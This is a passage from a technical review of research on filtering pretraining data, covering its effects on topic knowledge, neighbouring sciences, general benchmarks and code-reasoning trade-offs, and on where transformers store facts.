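The slowdown grows with model size because $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$. Going from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters raises the computation about 900-fold. Over that range, the slowdown would grow about fourfold if $\beta$ were 20% smaller than $\alpha$, and 30-fold if $\beta$ were half of $\alpha$.

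The exponents differ because larger unfiltered models keep learning medical facts, including rare ones, while larger filtered models can improve on medical text mostly by getting better at English and neighboring subjects. Marosi and Antal found in chess that this kind of support from the rest of the corpus shrinks, relative to what direct examples teach, as models improve.

The slowdown measures prediction, which token removal makes especially hard. A model that has seen only placeholders for medical terms must now read the terms themselves, which can worsen its predictions for the rest of the sentence. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that comparing losses favors loss masking, which acts directly on the loss, and they used exams partly for this reason. Both kinds of filtering brought the models close to chance on two of the exams, so the difference between 30-fold and 7,000-fold is a poor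 guide to how many exam questions a model can answer.

The larger slowdown did go along with slower relearning. The researchers further trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model's loss. They did the same with an unfiltered model after suppressing its medical knowledge with a common unlearning method. Document filtering required 1.5 times as many tokens as the unlearned model needed, loss masking 3 times as many, and token removal 13 times as many.

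Filtering also had to begin early. In models of up to 521 million parameters, starting it 40% of the way through training made it about 10 times less effective, measured by the slowdown. Label errors also weakened filtering a lot, and even a small increase in a good classifier's error rate had a noticeable effect.

### Narrow and wide filters on Wikipedia

A developer worried about stray facts on a topic could also remove the neighboring sciences. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) compared this with removing only the topic itself, using models with 254 million parameters trained on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The paper mainly tested a method that keeps knowledge of a topic in reserved parameters, and it used filtering as the comparison.

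Wikipedia has a service that scores each article on 64 topics, and the researchers assigned each article its highest-scoring topic. The narrow filter removed the biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. The wide filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. All models trained for the same number of steps, so the models trained on filtered data had more training on the remaining articles.

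The researchers measured loss on articles they had kept out of training and averaged it over three runs. The table gives the results as compute ratios, based on a curve they fitted to unfiltered models of four sizes. A ratio above 1 means the filtered model did better than the unfiltered one.

| Test articles | Narrow filter | Wide filter |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 0.93 | 0.33 |
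| Culture, geography, history and society | 1.10 | 1.15 |

The narrow filter was nearly as effective against biology as the wide one, and it harmed related subjects much less. For biology, a ratio of 0.05 is a 20-fold slowdown. That is not far from the 30-fold slowdown that document filtering caused in medicine, although the models and the text were very different.

This comparison is better evidence of dependence than Rathi and Radford's. The narrow filter kept every article classed as medicine, chemistry or environment, yet the model did slightly worse on those subjects. Shilov and colleagues conclude that removing biology inherently harms related fields. The true effect may be larger than the 7% in the table, because the model also trained more on the remaining articles. On general subjects, this extra training raised the ratio to 1.10. If the related subjects gained as much from it, removing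 biology must have lowered their ratio by about 15% to leave it at 0.93.

Some of this could still be collateral removal. Each article had only one label, so an article about a bacterium may have counted as biology even if half of it described the disease it causes. The measured effect may also be too small, because the remaining articles on medicine and chemistry contain some biology, and removing that too would probably have harmed the related subjects more.

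Even so, the related subjects depended far more on their own articles than on biology articles. Removing biology articles lowered their ratio from 1 to 0.93, and removing their own articles as well lowered it to 0.33. The drop to 0.33 is also much smaller than the drop in biology. This may be because Wikipedia has many biology articles that describe a single species in a fixed format, and no other category has articles much like them. An article about a river or a hospital has more in common with the geography and history articles that stayed in the corpus.

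The related articles also did little to prepare a model for learning biology later. Shilov and colleagues trained the filtered models further on a mixture that was half biology, until they predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model. The narrow filter had left its model with some knowledge of medicine, chemistry and environmental science, but that model still needed 85 million tokens of biology, compared with 92 million for the model from the wide filter. The original corpus contained about 137 million, so both models needed well over half as much biology as the unfiltered model had probably trained on.

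All of these results are measurements of loss. The models were too small to give useful answers on exams, so the experiment can't show whether a ratio of 0.93 means that a model has lost a few facts about medicine or only that it predicts some biological terms in medical articles less confidently. Wikipedia may also make the topics look easier to separate than they are on the open web, since its editors give most subjects their own article.

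### A test outside ordinary text

Some of these problems disappear when every item in the training data has a reliable label. Protein databases record which organism each protein comes from, so a filter can remove viral proteins almost without error. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, an October 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, used these labels to test filtering.

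The full training set held about 49.5 million proteins. One filter removed all viral proteins, which made up 0.9% of the set. A wider filter also removed nearly two million nonviral proteins that resemble viral ones, bringing the total removed to 4.8%. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on about 315 billion tokens each.

The researchers tested the models on two further tasks. In the first, a model ranked mutations of a protein by how likely they looked, and the researchers compared this ranking with laboratory measurements of the mutations' effects. A rank correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. In the second, they tested whether the model's internal activity reveals which distant parts of a protein's chain touch when it folds.

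| Parameters | Rise in loss on viral proteins, without viral proteins | Further rise without their relatives | Change in rank correlation on viral mutations, without viral proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.0005 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.0007 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.012 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.036 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.086 | −0.124 |

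On every measure, filtering hurt performance on viral proteins more in larger models, for much the same reason as in Rathi and Radford's experiment. Going from 8 million to 3 billion parameters raised the rank correlation on viral mutations by 0.196 for the unfiltered model, but by only 0.071 for the models trained without viral proteins. At 3 billion parameters, filtering also reduced precision by 2.8 percentage points in predicting which parts of viral proteins touch.

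Removing viral proteins from the training data hardly changed performance on other proteins. At every model size, the filtered model's loss on them stayed within 0.008 nats of the unfiltered model's. Increasing model size improved the ranking of non-viral mutations almost exactly as much with filtering as without it. The two largest filtered models predicted contacts slightly better than their unfiltered counterparts, by 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points.

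The wider filter directly tests collateral removal because, by design, it discards almost two million proteins from the group the researchers wanted to protect. Average loss on non-viral proteins still stayed within 0.006 nats of the unfiltered model's. But the average could hide some damage. If proteins that resemble viral ones made up 4% of the test sample and their loss rose by 0.1 nats, the average would rise by only 0.004.

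The average for viral proteins also hides large differences between families. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the rise in loss in the 3-billion-parameter model trained without viral proteins. The unfiltered model predicted this family best, so predictions for it had the most room to get worse. On the family that includes influenza, the filtered model ranked mutations almost as well as the unfiltered one.

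The researchers also tried removing only the virus families that infect humans, or only those that infect organisms with complex cells, such as animals and plants. The 650-million-parameter model got worse mostly on the removed families. Where it seemed to get worse on other families, there were usually too few test sequences for a reliable estimate. A protein model apparently learns each family largely from that family's own members.

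Training on the removed proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance and cost less than $80 even for the largest model. It also made the models slightly worse on other proteins. By the time the 650-million-parameter models had caught up on viral proteins, their loss on other proteins had risen by 0.011 to 0.026 nats, a larger change than filtering had caused.

#### Where the comparison with text ends

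These results support two conclusions from the text experiments: filtering has a larger effect on larger models, and it can leave neighboring material almost intact. They are weaker evidence about whether one science depends on another. An article on retroviruses may explain how cells copy their genes, which also helps a reader understand organisms unrelated to viruses. The sequence of a retroviral protein contains no such explanation, so removing it takes away much less information that could be useful for other topics.

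The wider filter shows that related proteins from other organisms can partly substitute for viral ones. It found those proteins by comparing sequences, but no comparison that simple will find every paragraph that teaches some virology.

The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and they trained each one far less than the original models whose design they copied. The damage to performance on viral proteins was still growing when training stopped, so longer training would probably have increased it. The tests also measure how well a model predicts properties of proteins, and nobody knows how this translates into an ability to do useful or harmful laboratory work.

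### Whether a filter can spare useful biology

Researchers disagree about how well these methods could guard against dangerous biology. Shilov and colleagues warn that many concepts have both harmful and beneficial uses, so they think a developer who filters must either leave some dangerous text in the corpus or remove text that is useful for other purposes. Rathi and Radford also think filtering is hard to get right for such concepts, because what matters is how the model behaves with a user. They still consider filtering the safer option until better safeguards exist, and suggest that trusted users could have access to an unfiltered model.

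The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data had little knowledge of dangerous pathogens. The researchers report that the models' general capabilities, which they tested partly with high-school and college biology questions, were essentially unaffected. If dangerous and useful biology were inseparable, removing so much of the dangerous material should have visibly reduced the models' knowledge of useful biology.

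Both sides can be right, because "inseparable" can mean different things. Sometimes harmful and useful passages merely sit next to each other in the same document. Token filtering helps with this, and in the medicine experiment it preserved more biology for the same effect on the removed topic. In other cases, a model needs one subject to learn another. In the Wikipedia experiment, removing biology slightly reduced the model's knowledge of medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

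Filtering is hardest when the same fact serves both purposes. How a virus enters a human cell matters to someone designing a vaccine and to someone trying to make the virus more dangerous. A filter must either keep this fact or remove it, however precise it is. O'Brien and colleagues' results don't address this problem, because a test of college biology covers material outside the removed topic.

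The scoring in these experiments makes the problem easy to overlook. Rathi and Radford counted virology and immunology as medicine, so a filtered model's inability to answer questions about them counted as a success, even though it would be a loss for an immunologist who wanted to use the model. The same problem arises with "inactivated vaccine", a term on O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list. If filtering reduces a model's knowledge of vaccines, this may lower only its score on the topic the developer wanted to remove, and not its score on neighboring sciences.

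How much useful knowledge a model loses through filtering depends heavily on how broadly the developer defines the topic to remove. A narrow definition, such as specific methods for making a pathogen spread more easily, would leave most vaccine research in the corpus. But it would also leave more related text, from which a model could learn part of what the developer wanted to remove.

### What school and college tests miss

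Filtering should do the most damage to the most specialized parts of an adjacent science, which school and college tests hardly cover. Facts taught in a college course appear in so many documents that a filter will leave many copies of each. But a fact that specialists rely on, such as which cell line works best for growing a certain virus, may appear in only a handful of papers, and the filter may remove all of them.

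Such tests are also too coarse to detect small losses. On a test with 400 questions, a model that scores 50% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so a real fall of 2 points would be hard to tell from chance. A very large model may also answer nearly every college question correctly with or without the filter, in which case the test would not detect any loss of more advanced knowledge.

Expert work also includes tasks unlike any multiple-choice test, such as noticing that a result looks wrong, choosing between two methods, or working out why an experiment failed. These tasks combine facts from several fields, often including the removed one. A model might answer separate biology questions as well as before but give worse advice on a project that also requires some virology.

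Loss on research papers is a somewhat closer measure of expert knowledge, and Rathi and Radford measured it on papers from a site where biologists post new work. They first removed medical documents from this test set, then individual off-topic tokens. This made sense because they wanted to measure biology alone, but it also left out many of the passages in which biologists use medical knowledge, where a biologist would be most likely to notice that the model had never been trained on medicine.

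A more informative test could adapt the method of O'Brien and colleagues, who had a language model write questions from the abstracts of papers on the removed topic. It would instead use recent papers in the closest fields, such as vaccine design or outbreak tracking, and leave out any question that a specialist would judge to be about the removed topic. If a filtered model scored as well as an unfiltered one on those questions, that would be much stronger evidence than a college biology score that useful research knowledge had survived.

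## What happens to general knowledge and reasoning

Filtering out text about dangerous biology, weapons or medicine hardly changed models' scores on broad tests, partly because few of the questions cover any one narrow topic. Most of the facts needed for the other questions still appear in documents that the filter keeps. Researchers also usually replace the removed text, so the filtered model trains on as much text as before. Removing a whole source, such as books, or changing the balance between code and prose has larger effects. These experiments give the best evidence on whether a subject contributes anything beyond its own facts.

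### How an average hides a lost topic

Suppose a topic supplies 1% of the questions on a four-option test, and the unfiltered model scores 65% in every subject. If filtering removes everything the model knew about the topic, its score on those questions falls from 65% to 25%. Its overall score falls by 1% of 40 points, or 0.4 points. In general,

$$\text{fall in the average} = q \times \ell \times (s - c)$$

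where $q$ is the topic's share of the questions, $\ell$ is the chance-corrected loss of knowledge, $s$ is the unfiltered model's score on the topic's questions, and $c$ is the score from guessing.

On a test of 14,000 questions, about the size of MMLU, a score of 65% has a standard error of 0.4 points, so someone comparing the two models' average scores could not tell a total loss of the topic from noise. On a test of 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.5 points. Comparing the models question by question reduces this noise, because both models get many of the same questions right, but it doesn't remove the differences between training runs. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) trained five copies of each of its 4.2-billion-parameter models from different random starting points. On a test of whether one statement follows from another, it reports standard errors of 0.3 to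 1.1 points across the copies.

The formula can also show when a fall in score is too large to come only from questions on the filtered topic. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, from 44.9%. If the unfiltered model was equally good at every subject, losing all knowledge of a topic that makes up 1% of the questions would lower the average by only 0.2 points. The other 1.5 points must come from other subjects, such as ordinary biology, or from chance differences between two individual models.

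General knowledge is also spread across many websites. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) tested the effect of leaving out websites whose owners have opted out of automated collection. Models with 1.5 billion parameters acquired general knowledge about as well without these sites as with them. Excluding major publishers did lower performance in specialized fields such as biomedical research, where fewer other sites would carry the same facts.

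Some broad tests hardly depend on stored facts. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) trained small models on Wikipedia while keeping factual knowledge separate from the rest of what they learned. This did not reduce their overall performance on five tests of common sense, everyday situations and easy science questions, so a filtered model could lose many facts and still do well on tests like these.

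### The cost of having less text

If a developer removes documents and doesn't replace them, the model loses training text as well as a topic. A scaling law, which is a formula fitted to the losses of many trained models, gives an estimate of what the missing text costs. The best-known one comes from the experiments that Hoffmann and colleagues ran in 2022 for a model called Chinchilla:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

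$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the fit, lists the original estimates as $E = 1.693$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.339$ and $\beta = 0.285$.

The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 8% of the documents. If the researchers had not replaced them, and if the removed documents were of average length, the training text would have shrunk from 550 billion tokens to 506 billion. Only the last term of the formula changes:

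$$\frac{410.7}{(5.06 \times 10^{11})^{0.285}} - \frac{410.7}{(5.5 \times 10^{11})^{0.285}} \approx 0.0045 \text{ nats}$$

For a model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens, the formula predicts a loss of about 2.07 nats. Removing 8% of the tokens would raise that by 0.2%, the same effect as making the model 7% smaller. With only 29 billion tokens, removing 8% would raise the loss more, by about 0.010 nats.

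The exact figure depends on the fit. When *Chinchilla Scaling* refitted the formula with five unusual training runs included, it got $B = 12{,}530$ and $\beta = 0.452$, which would give a rise of 0.0024 nats at 550 billion tokens. The new value of $B$ is extremely uncertain. The original models' parameter counts have also caused confusion, but *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the key results hold under three interpretations of them.

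The formula treats all text as interchangeable, so it describes the effect of losing a random 8% of the text, not of losing a topic. In the Persian experiment by Oji and colleagues, losing text that mentioned the subjects of the tested facts did far more harm than losing a similar amount of other text.

### Removing whole sources

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) removed much larger parts of a corpus, the 800-gigabyte Pile. They sorted its 22 sources into nine groups, then trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters on the full collection and nine more, each with one group missing, without replacing the missing text. They then trained every model to answer questions and tested it on 27 sets of questions from different fields.

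The table gives the change in score relative to the model trained on the full collection. OpenWeb is a smaller collection of web pages than Common Crawl, and PubMed holds biomedical papers.

| Group removed | Share of the text | Average change | Change on the most closely related questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27% | −4.8 | −6.2 (web) |
| Code and mathematics | 19% | −0.1 | – |
| PubMed | 15% | −1.2 | −5.8 (biomedical) |
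| Academic papers | 13% | +0.2 | +2.2 (academic) |
| Legal texts | 9% | −0.6 | – |
| Books | 7% | −2.7 | +1.0 (books) |
| OpenWeb | 7% | −1.4 | −4.1 (web) |
| Wikipedia | 2% | −0.3 | −1.3 (Wikipedia) |
| Social media and forums | 1% | +0.4 | – |

The amount of text removed does not explain these results. The corpus contains about a third as much text from books as from code and mathematics, but removing the books did far more damage. Removing academic papers did not lower the model's score on academic questions, while removing Common Crawl lowered it by 5.9. Longpre and colleagues suggest that web pages and books already cover much of what the academic questions ask. Performance on biomedical questions depended more on biomedical text, as it did in the experiment with publishers.

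The smaller differences are unreliable because there was only one model of each kind. For example, removing the social media group, which was 1% of the text, lowered scores on web and common-sense questions by more than 3 points and raised scores on academic questions by a similar amount. All nine filtered models did worse than the full model on web and common-sense questions, but this might only mean that the full model happened to do well on them. The drop after removing Common Crawl is large enough to take seriously, though part of it may come from training on a quarter less text.

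### Code and reasoning

Many developers believe that training on computer code improves reasoning in ordinary language. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) found that a model with 2.6 billion parameters did better on most reasoning tests when its training data included code. But Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) pointed out in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* that the model given code was trained on about 42 billion tokens, while the comparison model was trained on about 26.5 billion. The extra training could have produced the improvement.

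Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, trained six models with 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each, varying the share of code from none to all. With 25% code, the average score on language-based reasoning tests was 3.4% higher than with no code. This is a relative increase, equal to less than two points on a score of 50. Reasoning scores held up until code reached 75% of the text, but the model trained only on code scored 18.3% lower than the one trained on none.

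Factual knowledge only got worse as the share of code in the training data grew. Scores on trivia-style questions fell by 3.4% when the data was a quarter code, 31% when it was three quarters code, and 86% when it was all code. When the total amount of data is fixed, every token of code replaces a token of ordinary text, which contains most of the facts.

Petty and colleagues trained 374-million-parameter models in two ways to separate the effect of adding code from the effect of losing text. In one series, code replaced part of 132 billion tokens of text. In the other, the models trained on all 132 billion tokens of text plus up to 132 billion tokens of code. The researchers trained five copies for each mixture, which makes these results more reliable than most in this area.

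Training on code helped in both series when the answer had a strict structure. In one test, the model translates English sentences into logical formulas, including sentences with familiar phrases in unfamiliar positions. On the harder sentences in one version of this test, the fitted trend implies a gain of about 15 percentage points from no code to all code. Multiple-choice arithmetic also improved, but when code replaced text, the benefit peaked at 40% to 50% code.

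Scores on some tests of general knowledge and language fell as the share of code rose, even when the models trained on all of the text, so losing text can't be the whole explanation. Petty and colleagues suspect that a larger share of code weakens what models learn about the structure of human language. Code and text might also compete for a model's capacity, since Gu and colleagues found that training on one kind of text can stop a small model from learning facts in another.

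Code made results more uneven across BigBench, a large collection of tests. When code replaced text in the training data, scores on some multiple-choice tasks clearly improved, but the average change across these tasks was too small to distinguish from chance. This experiment therefore does not show that code improves reasoning in general.

#### What code might teach

Code could help by making a model better at notation. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) proposes this as the reason small models trained on a lot of code are better at calling software tools, which requires output in a fixed format. Braces, colons and quotation marks in the right order are common in code and rare in prose, and code provides billions of examples of balanced brackets and paired quotation marks.

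Petty and colleagues tested a similar idea by checking whether the parentheses in their models' logical formulas balanced. Models trained on more code wrote correct formulas more often, but their parentheses were hardly more likely to balance. The improvement came from putting the right words in the right places. Notation may still matter for tool use, because these models had practiced writing the formulas for 10,000 training steps before the test, and a model without that practice might benefit more from having seen code.

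Another possibility is that code teaches procedures, such as carrying out steps in order or keeping track of changing values. The influence estimates by Ruis and colleagues support this indirectly, since they linked mathematical answers to documents that demonstrate a method. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, replacing up to half of one web corpus with Python code greatly improved scores on a test of tracking a changing situation, while scores on the other language tasks held steady. The gains were less clear with a second web corpus, probably because it already contained some code.

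The order of training also matters. Aryabumi and colleagues trained one model on equal amounts of code and text, then trained it further on mostly text. It did 8.2% better on reasoning and 4.1% better on factual questions than a model trained only on text. A small share of code therefore need not reduce a model's factual knowledge if the model trains on enough text afterwards.

*Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) compared many existing models and estimated that language reasoning is best when code makes up 15% to 25% of the training data. That is close to the 25% that worked best for Aryabumi and colleagues. But models trained on different shares of code also differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that code caused the better reasoning.

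### Mathematics and science

In an experiment with 100 billion tokens, *MixtureVitae* (2025) removed a part of its training data that combined mathematics, reasoning and instruction-following examples. The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, fell from 47% to 3%. Removing the web text instead lowered it only to 41%. Removing the mathematics, reasoning and instruction data also caused the largest fall in the average score across all tests.

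This is strong evidence that small models need worked problems to solve similar ones, but weak evidence that mathematics improves reasoning in other subjects. The removed data included many kinds of exercises, and some of its effect on other tests may come from practice at answering questions. A better test would remove mathematics alone, keep the other exercises, and measure reasoning about subjects such as law or history.

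For science, the closest experiment varied how much of each topic a model trained on. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a corpus of 200 billion tokens by 24 topics, such as health or sports, and by 24 formats, such as tutorials or news articles. They had a large language model label sample pages, then trained two small classifiers to label the rest.

The researchers trained 512 very small models on random mixtures of topics and another 512 on random mixtures of formats. They fitted a statistical model to predict performance on MMLU and HellaSwag from the mixture, then searched for the mixture with the best predicted performance. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens of that mixture. The chosen topic mixture raised the share of science and technology from 4.1% to 25.5% and cut entertainment from 8.1% to 3.7%. The chosen format mixture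 raised academic writing from 2.7% to 16.9% and tutorials from 3.6% to 20.3%.

The researchers tested each model on nine sets of questions. Three of these, two from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge and one called OpenBookQA, are about school science. The table shows their average separately from that of the other six.

| Training text | School science (3 tests) | Other subjects (6 tests) | All nine tests |
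|---|---|---|---|
| Original mixture | 46.7 | 54.0 | 51.6 |
| New mixture of topics | 53.3 | 53.9 | 53.7 |
| New mixture of formats | 49.8 | 55.2 | 53.4 |
| Both | 52.5 | 55.7 | 54.6 |

Changing the topics raised scores on the school-science tests by 6.6 points but did not change the average on the other tests. The model seems to have learned science from the extra science text, with no sign that its reasoning improved elsewhere. However, the new mixture also contained less text on other topics, and the resulting losses could have hidden a benefit. Changing the formats produced a smaller gain in science but improved scores on eight of the nine tests, which suggests that a text's format has broader effects than its topic.

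A mixture of topics that raises the score on one test can lower it on another. When Wettig and colleagues chose topics only for MMLU, its score rose from 30.3% to 32.3%, but HellaSwag fell from 57.5% to 52.7%. When they chose topics only for HellaSwag, the mixture had about half as much science as the original, and MMLU fell by just 0.2 points. This small drop doesn't show that science is unimportant for the broad knowledge MMLU covers, because a score of 30% is already close to guessing and had little room to fall.

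### Whether topic or quality matters more

Books and scientific papers cover different subjects from ordinary web pages, and people write and edit them more carefully. If a model gets worse when trained without them, the cause could be the missing facts or the missing examples of careful explanation.

Longpre and colleagues used a classifier to score documents in a web corpus by their resemblance to Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. In two separate experiments, they removed the lowest-scoring and the highest-scoring documents, taking out 27% of the corpus each time to hold the amount of text constant. The model's average score on questions rose by 1.2 without the lowest-scoring documents and fell by 3.1 without the highest-scoring ones.

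The classifier's quality ratings did not predict which subjects would benefit from filtering. It rated academic and biomedical documents low, but removing the lowest-rated 9% of the corpus raised scores on academic and biomedical questions by about 6 points each. Scores on questions about books fell with every quality filter the researchers tried. These comparisons control for the amount of text but not for its topics, because a filter that selects text resembling Wikipedia will also remove more from some subjects than from others.

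Wettig and colleagues measured how much of a quality filter's benefit comes from the change in topics it causes. They studied FineWeb-Edu, a classifier that rates how educational a page is. Selecting the highest-rated pages raised the share of science and technology from 4.1% to 15.8% and more than doubled the share of health. To separate the effect of this new mix from the effect of choosing higher-rated pages, they kept the filtered text's proportions of topics and formats but picked pages at random within each category.

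| Filter | Gain in average score | Share from topics alone | Share from formats alone | Share from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.6 points | 29% | 33% | 84% |
| DCLM-fasttext | 3.5 points | 9% | 16% | 35% |

Most of FineWeb-Edu's benefit came from choosing certain topics and formats. The second filter, DCLM-fasttext, selects text resembling a reference collection that consists mostly of conversations with GPT-4. Most of its benefit came from choosing particular pages within each category. The percentages are rough, because an error of half a point in one average would change the 84% by about 19 percentage points. They still show that neither topic nor quality explains all of the benefit, and that the split between them depends on how a developer defines quality.

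The same experiment shows why loss on general web text is a poor substitute for test scores. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu's selection had an average test score 2.6 points higher than the model trained on unfiltered text, even though its loss on ordinary web pages was about 0.19 nats higher. That difference in loss is nearly 20 times the estimated increase from having 8% less text at this length of training.

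Rewriting a document can change how it presents its content without deliberately changing its subject. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) trained a language model to produce more training data by rewriting existing documents. Some rewrites put the content into a more structured form, and others only rephrased it. In experiments with 400-million-parameter models, leaving out the structured versions lowered world-knowledge scores by 4.6% and common-sense reasoning scores by 2.6%. Leaving out the rephrased versions lowered HellaSwag scores by 4.0%.

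These results suggest that clear organization makes facts easier to learn, but they don't show how much, because the model that rewrites the text may also add information or make the text more like a test. Aryabumi and colleagues found a similar benefit from better code. In models trained only on code, replacing a tenth of the code with artificial Python problems with formally checked solutions raised language-reasoning scores by 9%. But the new problems may also have covered different subjects from the code they replaced.

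The best control for an experiment that removes a topic would be a model trained after removing the same amount of equally well-written text on unrelated subjects. Replacing medical textbooks with average web pages, for example, changes both the topics and the quality of the training data. If the model's general scores then fell, part of the drop might be due to the lower quality of the text.

### What general tests miss

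Like college biology tests, broad tests contain many questions about widely repeated facts. BigBench's general-knowledge task includes a question about how many legs horses have, which a model could probably answer even if it were trained without any documents about animals. Li's questions about obscure places and institutions would be more sensitive to the removal of a source, if researchers used them to compare models trained with and without it.

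Short answers also reveal little about how well a model can explain something. A model might pick the right option but leave out an important step or add a false detail when it has to write a full page. Aryabumi and colleagues had another language model judge open-ended answers to 200 prompts. The models trained with code beat the text-only model more often than they lost to it, by 6.6 percentage points. With only 200 prompts, the sampling error on that margin is about 6 or 7 points, so this result is weak evidence that code improved the answers.

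Most tests also cover one subject at a time, so they can miss a model's failure to connect subjects. For example, disease delayed construction of the Panama Canal until workers controlled the mosquitoes. A model trained without medicine might know when the canal opened and who built it but be unable to explain why the mosquitoes mattered. Its history score would barely change, because few history questions require medical knowledge.

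#### Larger models

Most of the models in these experiments had fewer than 3 billion parameters, and many commercial models are far larger. VentureBeat's *Code in pre-training data improves LLMs performance at non-coding tasks* reports that Aryabumi and colleagues could not afford to test very large models but expected their findings to hold at that scale. They had found the same pattern at 470 million and 2.8 billion parameters, which is only a sixfold range. Scores on factual questions nearly tripled over that range, so a larger model has much more knowledge that a change in the training data could affect.

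Larger models may also be more sensitive to gaps in their training data. Longpre and colleagues tested models on text from different years than their training data. Each year of mismatch lowered the score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters by 0.4 points on average, but lowered the score of a model with 20 million parameters by less than 0.1. Nobody has measured how much a very large model would make up for such gaps by learning from passing mentions.

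The damage would at least be easier to detect in such a model. If it scored 90% on a four-option test, losing all knowledge of a topic covered by 1% of the questions would lower its average by 0.65 points. On 14,000 questions, the standard error would be 0.25 points, compared with 0.4 for a model that scores 65%.

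## Where in the network a topic's knowledge lies

Filtering the training data keeps a topic out of a model from the start. A developer who already has a trained model might prefer to delete the topic from the network, which would be easy if knowledge of it were all in one place. Ordinary training mixes that knowledge with other knowledge, but some newer training methods collect much of it in a part of the network that the developer can switch off.

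### How a transformer recalls a fact

A transformer turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has two main parts, an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. The attention layer moves information between positions, so the vector for "Tower" can include information from the word "Eiffel" before it. The feed-forward layer then processes each position separately. Both layers add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, so later blocks can use what any earlier block has added.

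A feed-forward layer consists of thousands of units. Each unit $i$ has a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, which are both vectors that the model learns in training. For an input vector $x$, and leaving out some constants, the layer computes

$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

In simple versions, the function $f$ replaces negative numbers with zero. A unit is therefore active when the input resembles its key, and it then adds its value to the vector. For example, a unit that is active on "Eiffel Tower" might add a value that makes "Paris" a more likely next word.

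Geva and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, noted that this calculation is almost the same as one in an earlier kind of network built to look up stored items. They conjectured that each key detects a pattern in the text and that its value represents the tokens likely to come next. These layers have plenty of room for such patterns, since they make up two thirds of a typical language model for code, according to *Looking into Black Box Code Language Models* (2024).

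Later, in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai and colleagues identified the units that contributed most to a model's answer on a particular fact. Suppressing those units weakened the model's expression of the fact, and amplifying them strengthened it. They tested only fill-in-the-blank questions and left open how the units interact and whether a model can reason with knowledge stored this way.

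Meng and colleagues located facts with a method called causal tracing, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It runs the model several times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. On the normal prompt, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. The experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001.
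3. The experimenter repeats the noisy run but restores the original output of a few neighboring layers at one position. If the probability rises again, those layers carried information about the answer.

If the restored layers raised the probability to 0.4, they would have recovered 43% of the probability lost to the noise. On average, restoring early and middle feed-forward layers had the largest effects. Meng and colleagues then developed an editing method, ROME, which changes one feed-forward layer so that the model gives a new answer. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject's name. Edits to middle layers carried over best to other wordings without changing the answers about similar subjects. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) reports that causal tracing also pointed to the earlier feed-forward layer in a two-layer toy model.

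### Why tracing a fact does not show where to edit it

If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, editing that fact should work best in the layers where tracing finds it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Editing methods usually change layers 4 to 9 of GPT-J, but tracing placed many of the facts elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

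The edits worked anyway. With ROME, they achieved 99% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at layer 6, and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this only to 94.8%.

Editing worked so well in most layers that there was little variation in success for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other tasks, such as erasing a fact or making the model more confident of it. Tracing helped predict success in one task, which they had designed to resemble the tracing procedure, though the choice of layer mattered much more even there.

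One possible explanation is that an edit can work without changing the stored fact. Every layer adds to the same vector, so an edited layer can add enough evidence for the new answer to outweigh the old one, wherever the old one comes from. A successful edit would then show only that the layer can affect the answer. Tracing has a similar limit because it follows information through the network during one prediction without identifying the parameters that hold it.

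More recent work hasn't used the lookup idea to map where individual facts are stored. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still describes knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of the feed-forward layer. The experiments give good evidence that models recall facts largely through these layers, but they don't show that each fact has its own location.

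### Whether experts specialize in subjects

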